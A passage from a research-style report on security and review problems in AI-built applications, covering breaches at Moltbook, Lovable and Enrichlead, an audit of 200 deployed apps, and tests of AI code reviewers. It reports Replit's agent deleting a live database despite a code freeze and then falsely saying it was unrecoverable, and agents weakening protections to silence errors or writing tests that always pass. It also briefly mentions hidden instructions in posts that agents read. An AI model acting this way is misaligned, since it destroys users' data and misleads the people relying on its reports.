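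Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has published larger increases, based on telemetry from about 22,000 developers. Review time rose by 441%, a figure that Michels and colleagues also report, and incidents (failures in live software) per pull request rose by 242.7%.

Neither increase shows that AI caused the problem. Review time can include days when a pull request waits unread. Incidents per pull request can rise because each pull request is larger, even if the code is no worse line for line. Companies may also have changed their deadlines, staff or incident reporting over the same period. Faros AI also has a commercial interest in alarming figures, which give managers a reason to buy its measurements.

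CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, compared 470 pull requests and reported about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-written ones as in the human-written ones. These issues were in proposed changes, so developers may fix them before any user sees them. Developers may also give AI different kinds of tasks from the ones they do themselves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI. CodeRabbit also benefits from the finding that AI-written code needs more review.

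*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a company study, tested whether reviewers let more faults through in AI-written changes by measuring how often developers followed a change with a bug fix within a week. They did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes than after other changes. But they also followed AI-labelled changes with a new feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests that they were just busier. Once the study adjusted for this, the difference in bug fixes fell to 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

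This is some reassurance that faster output needn't mean more repairs. But the study counted only fixes by the same author in the same repository. A flaw like the one in Home Assistant's error log wouldn't be counted until somebody noticed it, which can take years.

The evidence on whether people are reviewing less is also mixed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found review rates below 30% for the most heavily automated contributors to AI research projects. Human review may be catching up with agents' output in some projects while falling further behind among the heaviest users.

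### Ways to read less code

Agarwal and colleagues investigated why such measurements conflict. They gathered 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, then analysed a sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026 that discussed code review. A language model did the first sorting, and the researchers used the results to build a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. Their main claim is that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on how much expertise the reviewers have and how the team organises the work.

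The theory is a set of ideas to test, since its sources record what people believe. They include vendors' advertising, accounts from enthusiastic early adopters and possibly AI-written text. But the theory helps explain why a team of experienced engineers and a lone founder could get opposite results from the same agent.

People disagree about what to do when there is more code than anyone can read, and one proposal is to make each change smaller. Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier research linked the size and spread of a change to how well reviewers find defects, and Rahman and colleagues' respondents gave limited size as a reason to trust an AI-written change. But splitting 8,254 lines into 50 changes still leaves 8,254 lines to read, and it can hide faults that arise from how the pieces work together. For example, a reviewer of a change that adds a notes field to the swimming club's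 page would find nothing wrong with it, because the access rule is missing from the database.

Teams could also review by risk, reading the code for logins, payments and personal data closely and leaving the rest to automated checks. If a tenth of the median application needed close reading, that would take about two to four hours, which is realistic even for a small team. But it is hard to know which tenth to choose. Home Assistant's flaw was in a page for viewing error messages, which a hurried reviewer could easily have put in the low-risk group. According to Rahman and colleagues, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues designed a layered, risk-based method with 17 practitioners, but they evaluated the design and didn't count the faults reviewers caught.

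A more radical proposal is to review the specification and the tests instead of the code. A specification states what the software must do, such as "a parent can see only their own child's record". It is much shorter than the code, and a person who can't program can check it. This approach depends heavily on someone thinking of the right rules. An average SusVibes task has about 67 tests of whether the feature works and three or four security tests, which catch flaws that all the others miss. A builder who never considers that strangers might try to use the software won't ask for a test that simulates this.

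Tests that an agent writes for its own code need checking too, because a test that always passes is useless. FrontierCode detects some useless tests by running the agent's new tests on the original code, where they ought to fail. A test that passes there hasn't detected the problem that the agent was supposed to fix.

### AI reviewers

The remaining proposal is to have an AI review the code. Agarwal and colleagues report that some practitioners now consider human review unnecessary, either because a separate AI can do it or because the agent can check its own work.

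In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 90 agent-written changes to Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the project's code and write and run their own tests, but couldn't see the stricter tests or the official solution.

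| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Average cost per review at high effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 12 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 0.8 cents |

Opus rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes at each setting. Suppose 600 changes arrive and 100 are wrong. At high effort, Opus would stop about 55 of the wrong changes, let about 45 through and hold up about 29 of the 500 correct ones. That is a useful filter for 12 cents a change, but a team couldn't rely on it as the only check.

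The true results may be better than they look, because some of the apparent mistakes may have been reasonable decisions. Shen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge whether each issue required what the stricter test checked. It judged that the issue clearly did for only 6 of the 55 wrong changes and did not for 32. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a harness with an AI reviewer, though the findings give little support for relying on one.

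Critics object that the author and the reviewer may share blind spots. A model that left out an access rule when writing code may also fail to flag the omission when reviewing it. Shen and colleagues didn't test this directly, because the changes came from various agents, but some of their results suggest that repeating a review with similar models adds little. They had replaced three changes by mistake, and when these were reviewed later, all three models accepted every one at every effort level, although at least two of the changes were wrong. When Opus reviewed 20 changes a second time at high effort, it never changed its verdict.

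Memory may be another source of shared error. Opus's training data apparently included many of the official Django solutions. When its reasoning drew on memory of the solution, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% otherwise. Harder changes might explain some of this gap. Still, a reviewer that recognises a problem may check the code less carefully.

A reviewing model from a different developer might have different weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues found that models and harnesses varied in which types of security flaw they avoided, and Compagna reports that Fable 5.1 wrote secure code for three tasks on which every other combination had failed. It is therefore sensible to use models from different developers to write and review code, but these results concern only writing, and a model that avoids a flaw in its own code won't necessarily notice it in someone else's.

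No human reviewed the same 90 changes, so the experiment can't show whether one would have done better than Opus. Even an imperfect AI reviewer is an improvement for a builder who would otherwise read none of the code. The builder still has to decide what to do with the reviewer's objections, and someone who can't read the code may just paste them back to the agent that wrote it.

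## How do prototypes reach real users without a decision, and what has followed?

Many prototypes go into use before anyone has reviewed their code, because no step requires anyone to decide whether they are ready. A builder publishes an app to see it on a phone, or colleagues start to rely on a shared link. A client may buy what they saw in a demonstration, and a founder may start taking payments. In each case somebody could have stopped this, but they often didn't realise it was happening.

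| Route | Who could have stopped it | Missing check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The builder presses publish | The builder, or the platform that hosts the app | Trying to read and change the data without logging in |
| Colleagues come to depend on an internal tool | The builder's manager or the IT department | A list of the tools staff use, and a company login in front of each one |
| People take a demonstration for a finished product | Whoever buys, approves or advertises it | A trial with a second account, to see whether it opens the first account's records |
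| A first version takes paying customers and nobody rebuilds it | The founder, before the first payment | A security review, and separate databases for building and for live use |

### The builder presses publish

A builder may publish an app only to share it with a friend, but publishing also lets strangers send requests to it. Deng and colleagues found that 984 of the 8,695 web applications in their collection, about 11%, were running at a public address. They also cite Lovable's report that its users were creating over 100,000 applications a day in early 2026. If the same share of those went live, that would be about 11,000 a day.

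The real share could be quite different, since the collection covers only open-source projects above a minimum size. But even 1,100 applications a day would be far too many to read. One careful reading of the median application in the collection would take 21 hours by the low estimate. At that rate, nearly 3,000 people would have to read for eight hours every day, so any check at this point has to be mostly automatic.

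Moltbook is the best-documented failure on this route. It is a social network for AI agents that became famous within days in January 2026. Its founder said on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, then browsed the site as ordinary visitors. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, they found a database key within minutes in the code that the site sends to every browser.

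Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a hosted database service popular with vibe coders. The visible key was of a type that Supabase designed to be public. It identifies the project, and row-level security rules then determine what each visitor may see. Moltbook had no such rules, so every visitor had administrator access to the database.

Anyone could read 1.5 million agent tokens (which work as passwords), about 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained keys to people's OpenAI accounts, so a missing setting at Moltbook also put them at risk of charges from OpenAI, an unrelated company. Visitors could also edit any post, which is especially dangerous on Moltbook because other people's agents read the posts and may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in them.

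Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last hole at 01:00 the next morning. The repair took four rounds. The first secured three tables and the second four more, but strangers could still change posts. After Moltbook fixed that, Wiz found three more open tables, one of which held 29,631 email addresses. A builder who repairs only what a complaint mentions could easily leave other holes open.

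Wiz's report on Moltbook describes what a stranger could have done and mentions no actual attack. But a second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the fault independently, so it can't have been hard to find. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that Wiz had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications.

A published prototype also stays online after its builder loses interest. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a builder described a small prototype that had been idle since November 2025. On 28 April 2026, somebody used its API key to run up about $6,000 in charges for Gemini, Google's AI model, before Google's automated systems suspended the project.

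The builder had kept the key in a settings file separate from the code, which is a standard precaution. But the prototype came from sample code exported by Google AI Studio, which copied the key into the browser files each time it built the site. This is one person's account of a billing dispute. If it is right, the builder could have found the problem immediately by searching the published files for the key, but not by reading the code they wrote. A spending limit or a date for taking the prototype offline would also have reduced the loss.

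Some people exposed their work without publishing it. Lovable let users mark a project as public, and many of them thought this only let others see the published app, the company told users, according to The Stack. It also let others read the chat used to build the project, even if the user had never published the app. Lovable made projects and chats private by default by December 2025, but in February 2026 it accidentally made the chats of public projects visible to others again while reorganising its permissions.

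Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) acknowledges that from 3 February to 20 April any Lovable user with a link to a public project could potentially read its chat history and source code. Private projects were unaffected. The company shipped a fix within two hours of a researcher's public report and admitted that its first response to users had been poor. The researcher had compared two projects by the same developer. A request to the one created in April was denied, while the same request to an older one, edited ten days before, returned all its source code. A platform that improves its defaults for new projects can therefore leave existing prototypes exposed.

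### Colleagues come to depend on an internal tool

Internal tools often come into use without a launch. Suppose an employee builds a page to replace a tedious spreadsheet, sends the link to two colleagues and adds the features they ask for. A month later, the spreadsheet is out of date and the whole team uses the page. None of them would say they had released software, and the IT department may not know the page exists. The team's manager is probably best placed to step in, because the manager can see that everyone has stopped using the official spreadsheet.

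The Israeli security company RedAccess found such tools while investigating "shadow AI", employees' unauthorised use of AI, for its customers. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), RedAccess counted about 380,000 publicly reachable assets built with Lovable, Replit, Netlify and Base44, another app builder. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data.

Axios checked several of the exposed applications itself. One listed a health company's active clinical trials across the UK, and another held a British cabinet supplier's full conversations with its customers. RedAccess also reported a couple's plan for a holiday in Belgium, including their dinner reservations, and a hospital application with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Some of the applications went offline within days, after RedAccess or Axios notified the companies.

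News outlets disagree about what the 5,000 refers to. WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* (2026), which Slashdot quotes, reports that more than 5,000 applications had virtually no security and that only around 40% of those exposed sensitive data. PPC Land puts that 40% at close to 2,000 applications, or about 0.5% of the 380,000. If the 5,000 instead counts the applications that exposed sensitive data, the share is about 1.3%.

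Neither percentage is a failure rate. The 380,000 assets include pages that their owners wanted everyone to see. RedAccess also found the applications by searching Google and Bing for the platforms' own web domains, which would miss anything at a company's own address or outside the search engines' indexes. RedAccess sells security services, so alarming numbers help its business. Its findings show that employees have put confidential material on these platforms, and journalists confirmed at least some of the cases. The findings don't measure how many colleagues relied on each tool.

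The platforms disputed the findings. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that RedAccess had given the company only 24 hours' notice and no list of affected users. He argued that public applications are supposed to be reachable, and that users can make them private with a single click. Lovable and Wix, which owns Base44, said they had not received the web addresses they would need to investigate. Wix added that the owners of two of the applications had deliberately made them public.

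These objections to the count are reasonable, but RedAccess also found that some tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. An employee who never opens the settings hasn't really decided to publish anything. A private default would have stopped many of these exposures without requiring anyone to understand access control. It wouldn't help a team whose only copy of its schedule is in an app that only the colleague who built it can repair.

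### People take a demonstration for a finished product

A demonstration usually runs on the builder's own account, with data the builder chose. The audience can't see what happens when a second customer logs in and requests the first customer's records. Everything they see works, so it is natural to think the product is nearly done.

Developing a prototype into the product can work. In *Rapid Prototyping: Lessons Learned* (1995), Scott Gordon and James Bieman reviewed several dozen case studies of rapid prototyping. Most reported success, including some in which the prototype became the final system. Teams are less likely to write up their failures, so the true success rate was probably lower. The cases also came from software developers, whereas someone selling an AI-built prototype may not know what work it still needs.

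Lovable had this problem with Linkable, a site that was built with its product and advertised it. Linkable turned a person's LinkedIn profile into a personal website. On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer changed a request the site sent to its database and received the email addresses of about 500 users. According to *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), he reported this publicly and Lovable denied there was a problem. Lovable then deleted its replies and took the site down, but later brought it back with a $2 charge.

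The next day Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, ran a script on 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. The script opened each homepage, recorded the page's requests, and altered them to fetch all the data instead of only the part the page needed. In 170 projects, at least one altered request worked. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys.

The script never logged in or looked beyond the homepages, so it may have missed faults. Showcased projects also aren't a random sample of what people build with Lovable. Still, two people found the first fault and had finished the scan by the next day, so Lovable could have run the same check before it featured a project.

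On 14 April another engineer announced that he had broken into several showcased sites. Albergotti (2025) reports in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that the engineer said he found people's debts, home addresses and secret keys in 47 minutes. Ten days later Lovable released a security scan, but Palmer found that it only checked whether a database had any access rules, so a rule that let everyone in would pass.

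Palmer tested Linkable again on 24 May, two months after the first warning. The database now refused improper requests from logged-in users, but it accepted them if he removed the part that identified the user. He added a record that marked his account as paid, without paying. By then Linkable was a paid service that a Lovable employee maintained.

Palmer works for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, which gave him a motive to look for faults and publicise them. But the flaw is also listed in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the copy of the entry published by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and includes Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application.

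That objection is hard to reconcile with what Lovable told its users. Albergotti reports that in April 2025 the company described sites built with its service as "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", but recommended a human security review for sensitive data. A customer with no technical training would probably remember the guarantee more than the recommendation. After Palmer published his findings, Lovable said its security was not yet as good as it wanted.

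Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Albergotti that the underlying design was risky. He recommends having a server decide what each person may see and fetch only that, rather than letting visitors query the database directly. Direct queries require a correct rule for every table, and Stamos considers the odds of getting this right "extremely low".

### A first version takes paying customers and nobody rebuilds it

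Programmers have long found that temporary code tends to stay. Brian Foote and Joseph Yoder described this in *Big Ball of Mud* (1997), an essay on why so much software lacks a clear structure. A programmer writes quick code to solve an immediate problem, intending to replace it later. Because the code works, replacing it never becomes urgent, and other work soon depends on it. Replacing it is even harder once there are paying customers, because a rebuild delays the features they are asking for.

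Acevedo's subscription service Enrichlead, Cito and Bork's main example, followed this pattern. It helped businesses find sales leads. As it gained customers, it became slow and unreliable, and in March 2025 he posted that he was "under attack". He had described on social media how he built it, and Indie Hackers' *Vibe coding has a security problem* suggests that some programmers took his posts as a challenge. The publicity attracted the attackers, but the service already had faults when customers began to pay.

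Users could find the secret keys in the code. The paywall was also easy to get around. Indie Hackers explains that a weak paywall may send the paid content to every visitor's browser and hide it with a styling rule, which anyone can switch off with the browser's own tools. Acevedo said repairs were taking him longer than usual because he wasn't technical. He shut Enrichlead down within hours of the article's publication.

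The same article offers non-programmers two fixes, which it calls "very flimsy". It advises them to keep keys in separate settings, as the builder with the $6,000 Gemini bill later did, and supplies a prompt for a paywall that runs entirely in the browser. It says that a paywall belongs on a server, but suggests that this might be too complicated for a non-technical founder. That may well be true, in which case the founder needs an engineer before charging anyone.

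In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that was still being built. SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, had spent nine days building the app for its members with Replit. The database already held real data, with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

SaaStr explained afterwards that the preview, where the builders tried out changes, used the same database as the live data. The builders had assumed that Replit kept the two separate. They had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent so eleven times in capital letters, but it still had permission to delete the data. A database that refuses delete commands protects the data even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

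The agent then told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it by hand, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr accused the agent of lying but also noted that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, which could be a simpler explanation for the false answer. Either way, anyone who relies on the agent's advice after an accident may give up on data they could have saved.

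Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. Lemkin's company welcomed the changes but pointed out that they still didn't enforce a code freeze.

Replit's documentation now says that a published app uses one database and the editor another, so changes during development don't directly alter live data. It also says that the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. These measures protect even builders who have never heard of the problem. They don't check whether the live app has proper access rules, so they would not have prevented the exposures at Moltbook or Linkable.

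Builders can also undo the separation between development and production databases. In a Replit forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user who understood the reasons for the separation still found it "a little annoying" and asked how to return to the old setup. Other users suggested asking the agent for a single database or pointing the live app at the development one. People who are still changing an app every day have a practical reason to remove this protection, even once the app has customers.

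### How much of the blame belongs to AI

People sometimes blame vibe coding before they know how a breach happened. In July 2025, strangers obtained about 72,000 images from Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated. The images included selfies and identity documents that users had submitted to prove who they were. Tea said the images came from an old storage system with data from before February 2024. The system was open to anyone who found its address. Many commentators blamed vibe coding, although the data dated from at least a year before Karpathy coined the term, when AI tools could not yet reliably build whole applications.

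The news site 404 Media soon reported a second exposure at Tea, of more than a million private messages, some only days old. We can't infer from the age of the images in the first breach how Tea built the system that held the messages. But the first breach alone shows that human programmers can leave private data open to strangers in much the same way as Moltbook did.

AI's role varies in the other cases too. Moltbook's founder had AI write all the code, but Wiz traced the exposure to a single database setting that a beginner coding by hand could also have missed. Lovable's exposure of chats in 2026 came from a change to the company's own permissions, so customers could not have prevented it by reviewing their apps' code.

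An educational app built with Lovable is a clearer example of faulty code. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the app's login check was reversed, giving anonymous visitors full access and blocking logged-in users. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. The researcher who found the fault reported it to Lovable's support team, which closed the ticket without replying. A reviewer, or a builder who tested the app both logged in and logged out, might have caught the error.

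AI can make such failures more common even where it doesn't introduce a new type of mistake, because it lets many more people put a database online, including people who have never heard of row-level security. These cases don't show whether an AI-built app is more likely to be exposed than a similar app built by a human beginner, because they include no comparison group.

### Automated attacks and unknown frequency

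One commenter on the Enrichlead article advised founders to cut corners on a first version, saying security is probably a low priority until the product makes reasonable money and attracts attackers. This advice relies on attackers ignoring small applications, but somebody used the key from the idle Gemini prototype, which had no users.

Attackers can find an application they have never heard of. Albergotti reported in May 2025 that they use automated tools to scan the internet for easy targets, such as computers with known, unrepaired faults. Stamos told him that attackers and defenders learned together in the 1990s, but vibe coders now face experienced opponents, including North Korean hackers.

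Finding a missing access rule was already easy in March 2025, when Palmer and Low did it with a simple script. Exploiting it took more effort, because someone had to inspect each site to work out which data was valuable. An AI agent can do much of that work, so a small app with a few hundred customers may now be worth attacking. Builders who plan to add access rules once an app becomes popular probably have less time than they think, and adding them before the app stores any real data is safer.

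These cases don't show how often AI-built prototypes fail. Michels and colleagues say their collection of deployment failures shows that such failures happen, but not how often, because they stopped adding cases once a pattern was clear. News reports are even more selective. Those problems became public because Moltbook was famous, a competitor's employee investigated Lovable, and Acevedo announced his troubles himself. Neither source would include a club whose members' records leaked unnoticed, or the many prototypes that work without trouble. To estimate a failure rate, researchers have to examine a random sample of deployed applications, including those nobody has complained about.

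## What faults do deployed AI-built applications contain?

Most of the deployed AI-built applications that researchers have examined closely contain serious security flaws. The best evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who audited a random sample of 200 live applications from their collection and found at least one flaw in 182 (91%). About a third of the flaws were normal prototype shortcuts that nobody removed before the application went online. There is less evidence about other faults, such as duplicated code and missing logs, and much of it comes from benchmarks or established projects.

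### How the audit worked

GitHub doesn't label projects as vibe-coded, so Deng and colleagues searched for traces that two tools leave. Claude Code creates a settings folder named after itself, and Lovable lists itself as the author in a hidden part of the web page. The search found 74,800 projects. The researchers kept 38,078 after dropping those that were tiny, huge, barely documented or meant as tutorials.

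They then checked who had written the code. Programmers save their work to a project's history in steps called commits, and coding agents usually sign theirs. They kept a project only if AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications. The method shows that AI wrote nearly all the code, but not whether anyone reviewed it, so the collection could include both carefully reviewed and unreviewed applications.

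The 200 came from the web applications in the collection that were online. The audit had four stages:

1. Four AI auditors read each application's code. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two used GPT-5.3-Codex, and the two in each pair had different security instructions. Together they produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws.
2. The researchers merged the duplicates with AI help and kept only flaws that AI had introduced. This left 2,125 candidates.
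3. An AI agent traced whether a visitor could actually reach each flaw, and tried to construct a harmless attack on the live site to prove it. This left 1,287.
4. Two of the researchers separately examined the code and the live site for each remaining candidate. They kept a flaw only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it, which left 1,186.

The last two stages rejected 44% of the distinct candidates, so unchecked findings from an AI auditor can greatly overstate how many flaws an application has.

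### What the audit found

The table shows the five most common types of flaw, which make up 79% of the total.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Flaws | Applications affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken access control | People can see or change data that they shouldn't | 339 | 64% |
| Injection | The application treats text from a visitor as a command or as code | 199 | 54% |
| Authentication failures | The checks on who is logged in are missing or don't work | 176 | 51.5% |
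| Cryptographic failures | Secrets have weak encryption or none | 112 | 36.5% |
| Security misconfiguration | The application runs with unsafe settings | 108 | 36.5% |

The researchers rated 219 of the 1,186 flaws critical and 561 high-severity, together 65.77% of the total. One application, a platform for healthcare providers, exposed a large amount of customer information through broken access control. It also had an injection flaw that would have given an attacker full control of its server.

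Larger applications had more flaws. Those with up to 5,000 lines of code had 2.1 on average, and those with over 20,000 lines had 12.4. Small applications had more flaws per line, but an attacker may need only one flaw, so the total matters more to the people whose data an application holds.

Access control may become harder to get right as an application grows. In July 2026 SecurityWeek reported on an analysis by the security company Xint. Flaws that let one user open another's records made up 11% of all flaws in small new applications and 28% in a larger existing one. The analysis covered only one large application, but the pattern makes sense because each new page or function is another place where an agent can leave out an access check.

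### Prototype decisions left in place

To find out how the flaws arose, two of the researchers read the faulty code, its comments and the commits that introduced it. They described each cause in their own words, then grouped the descriptions into eight "failure modes". The hallucination percentage in the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Failure mode | Flaws | Share of all flaws | Rated critical or high |
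| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden security rules | 658 | 55.5% | 58% |
| Demo-oriented design | 174 | 14.7% | 79% |
| Incomplete change propagation | 110 | 9.3% | 66% |
| Function-fix side effects | 100 | 8.4% | 77% |
| User-dependent security | 72 | 6.1% | 67% |
| Forgotten obligations | 50 | 4.2% | 90% |
| Hallucination | 13 | 1.1% | 62% |
| Insecure instructions | 9 | 0.8% | 100% |

Demo-oriented design, function-fix side effects, user-dependent security and forgotten obligations all involve choices that do little harm while an application is a prototype. Together they account for 396 flaws, a third of the total. These flaws are more severe than average, with 78% rated critical or high.

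**Forgotten obligations** are tasks that the agent marked as unfinished and never returned to. In one application, the login route looked up a user by email address and logged them in without checking a password. A "TODO" comment marked the password check as something to add once the database had a password field. Nobody added it, so anyone who knew a user's email address could get into their account. The shortcut was reasonable while the database held no real users. These flaws should be among the easiest to find, because a comment often marks the gap and a text search for "TODO" takes seconds.

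**Demo-oriented design** is a planned shortcut with no note to replace it. One application kept OAuth tokens, which give access to a user's account on another service, in the browser's storage. It first passed them through a function called "encrypt", which only converted them to Base64, a standard text encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. The code included a comment that this was for a demo. While the builder is the only user, only the builder's own tokens are at risk. A reviewer skimming the code could easily miss the problem because the function's name suggests that the tokens are safe.

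**Function-fix side effects** occur when the agent makes an error disappear by weakening a protection. In one application, logging in through Supabase kept failing, so the agent added another login route that bypassed it, with the username and password written into the code. To the builder, the problem was solved. Vibe coding seems especially prone to this because people often paste in an error message with no other instruction, as Karpathy did. The agent then has to restore a function without being told which protections to keep.

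**User-dependent security** covers steps that the agent leaves to a user who may not know about them. One agent wrote code that exported the database to backup files and left the user to exclude these files from the project's shared history, as an experienced programmer would do out of habit. The user uploaded the files, which contained names, email addresses and scrambled passwords, to a public GitHub project. Other such steps are replacing default passwords and updating software packages that have known flaws. The audit probably finds more user-dependent flaws than a study of private projects would, because a secret in a project's files is much more exposed if anyone can read the project.

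The remaining small groups have less to do with prototyping. In incomplete change propagation, the agent protects one part of the code but leaves the rest exposed. One agent added a key check to a new set of routes but left 11 older routes open. In the insecure instructions group, the agent followed instructions that were themselves unsafe. One project's instruction file had the agent put an OpenAI key in the code and "protect" it with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each character by a place or two.

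Hallucination here means the agent relied on something that doesn't exist. In one case it called an encryption function that the programming language doesn't have. The call failed, the error handling hid the failure, and the application kept storing secrets without effective encryption. Deng and colleagues point out that most invented functions break something visible, so the builder notices and the agent repairs them, leaving those that fail without visible symptoms.

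### Hidden security rules

More than half of the flaws broke a rule that every secure application has to follow but that the user never mentioned. These rules include scrambling passwords before storing them, checking what visitors type in, and enforcing permissions on the server. A user who asks for a page that shows customers their orders is unlikely to add that customers must not see each other's orders.

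Running the application doesn't reveal these flaws, because an ordinary user sees the same thing with or without the access rule, as with Home Assistant's error log. Suppose a customer's order appears at a web address ending in 1041. The builder opens it and sees the correct order, but to find out whether the order is private, they would have to log in as a different customer and open the same address. Clicking every button on the site wouldn't reveal the flaw, since none of them sends the forbidden request.

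One application had an injection fault. It put text from an outside service into a web page without escaping it, which means converting special characters so that the browser displays them instead of running them as code. Ordinary text appeared correctly, but if an attacker managed to put a script into that text, a visitor's browser would run it as part of the site.

The 55.5% figure is probably less precise than it looks. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they could count an insecure instruction only if the project's files preserved it, and most requests to an AI system are typed into a chat. A demo shortcut without a comment could also look like a rule the agent had never considered. Some of the 658 flaws may therefore be prototype decisions, which would put the true share of prototype decisions above a third. A missing rule also does not always mean that the agent was unaware of it.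 In the same paper's replay experiment, agents sometimes noted a risk and produced the insecure code anyway.

### How far the results can be trusted

Deng and colleagues didn't audit a matched group of human-written applications, so the study can't show whether AI-built software is worse. They include reference figures from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues web security problems. OWASP found broken access control in 3.74% of applications, compared with 64% in the audit, but Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly because the two datasets differ in scope and in how people looked for flaws. A fair test would put human-written applications of similar size, age and purpose through the same audit.

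The sample also limits the result, because all 200 applications had public code and were built with Claude Code or Lovable. The main findings were similar for both tools, which is some reassurance, but a company's private application could be better or worse. The builders worked at different times with whatever models the tools offered at the time, so the 91% doesn't describe any single generation of models. The audit didn't count users, and some of these sites may have had no visitors and no real data, so the 91% measures how common flaws are, not how often they harm people.

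Two people confirmed every flaw, which makes the use of AI auditors less of a concern. To check for flaws that all four auditors had missed, Deng and colleagues asked two outside security researchers to audit 20 of the projects without seeing the earlier results. The researchers found no new flaws. The paper concludes that the miss rate is probably below 15%, but because the sample was 20 projects, this limit applies to the share of projects with a missed flaw, not the share of flaws missed. The AI auditors also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure application used for training. Both the people and the AI may still have missed some subtle flaws, so the true total could be higher.

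### Other security scans

Escape, which sells security scanners, examined many more applications in much less depth. According to its *Methodology*, it scanned about 5,600 web applications and found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets and 175 exposures of personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers. Articles about the scan sometimes give a larger sample, perhaps because Escape also reports scanning 14,600 "assets", which include servers and other components as well as the applications.

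Escape's figures work out at about 0.4 vulnerabilities per application, compared with 5.9 in the audit. The results are compatible because the methods differ so much. Escape scanned the applications from the outside, in a passive mode that avoided disruptive tests, and kept only findings it was confident about. It couldn't see most of the server code, which contained 53% of the flaws in the audit. It also excluded sites that were recognisably about health or education, but still found medical records.

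Escape considers its total a lower limit, which is reasonable for vulnerabilities. The count of secrets is harder to interpret because Escape treats Supabase tokens as credentials, though some are meant to be public, like the key Wiz found in Moltbook's code. More than 4,000 of the applications came from Lovable, and Escape found many of them in a directory where builders promote their work. The page doesn't include the share of applications that had a flaw, so it can't be used to check the 91% figure.

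Some articles credit Escape with finding that 65% of vibe-coded applications have security issues and 58% have a critical one. A blog post by Andrei, *I Scanned 100 Vibe-Coded Apps for Security. I Found 318 Vulnerabilities*, gives the same percentages for an automated scan of 100 GitHub projects. The percentages are hard to accept from either source, because the post also reports that 70% of the applications lacked protection against forged requests. It rates this fault as critical, so at least 70% should have had a critical vulnerability.

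The smallest scan had the highest density of flaws. In *Vibe Coding in Practice: Flow, Technical Debt, and Guidelines for Sustainable Use*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues scanned seven early products of 500 to 6,000 lines of code each. They report 970 security issues, with 801 rated high severity, 113 medium and none low. These ratings total 914, and the paper doesn't explain the other 56.

Even if all seven products had 6,000 lines, this would be 23 issues per thousand lines, more than 50 times the density in the audit. The most likely explanation is that Waseem and colleagues counted everything flagged by one AI scanner, which came from their own laboratory. They mention no human check of the results. The findings still suggest which problems to look for, since over 70% involved unsafe handling of input, insecure file operations, or exposed passwords or keys.

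Newer tools seem to write safer code. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) analysed over 20,000 applications that the company had generated for the study, and found that security had improved since the early days of AI-written code, although several weaknesses remained very common. Xint also concluded that AI coding was getting better. But flaws in applications already online remain until somebody repairs them.

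### Duplicated and tangled code

Some faults harm nobody at first but make the software harder to change. In May 2026, da Mota and Gama gave Lovable, v0 and Replit the same prompt three times each, describing an application for recording wildlife sightings in a nature park (*Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, 2026). They then ran SonarQube on the code, which looks for known signs of poor code and estimates how long the repairs would take.

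| Tool | Average lines of code | Duplicated lines | Estimated repair time, three applications together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
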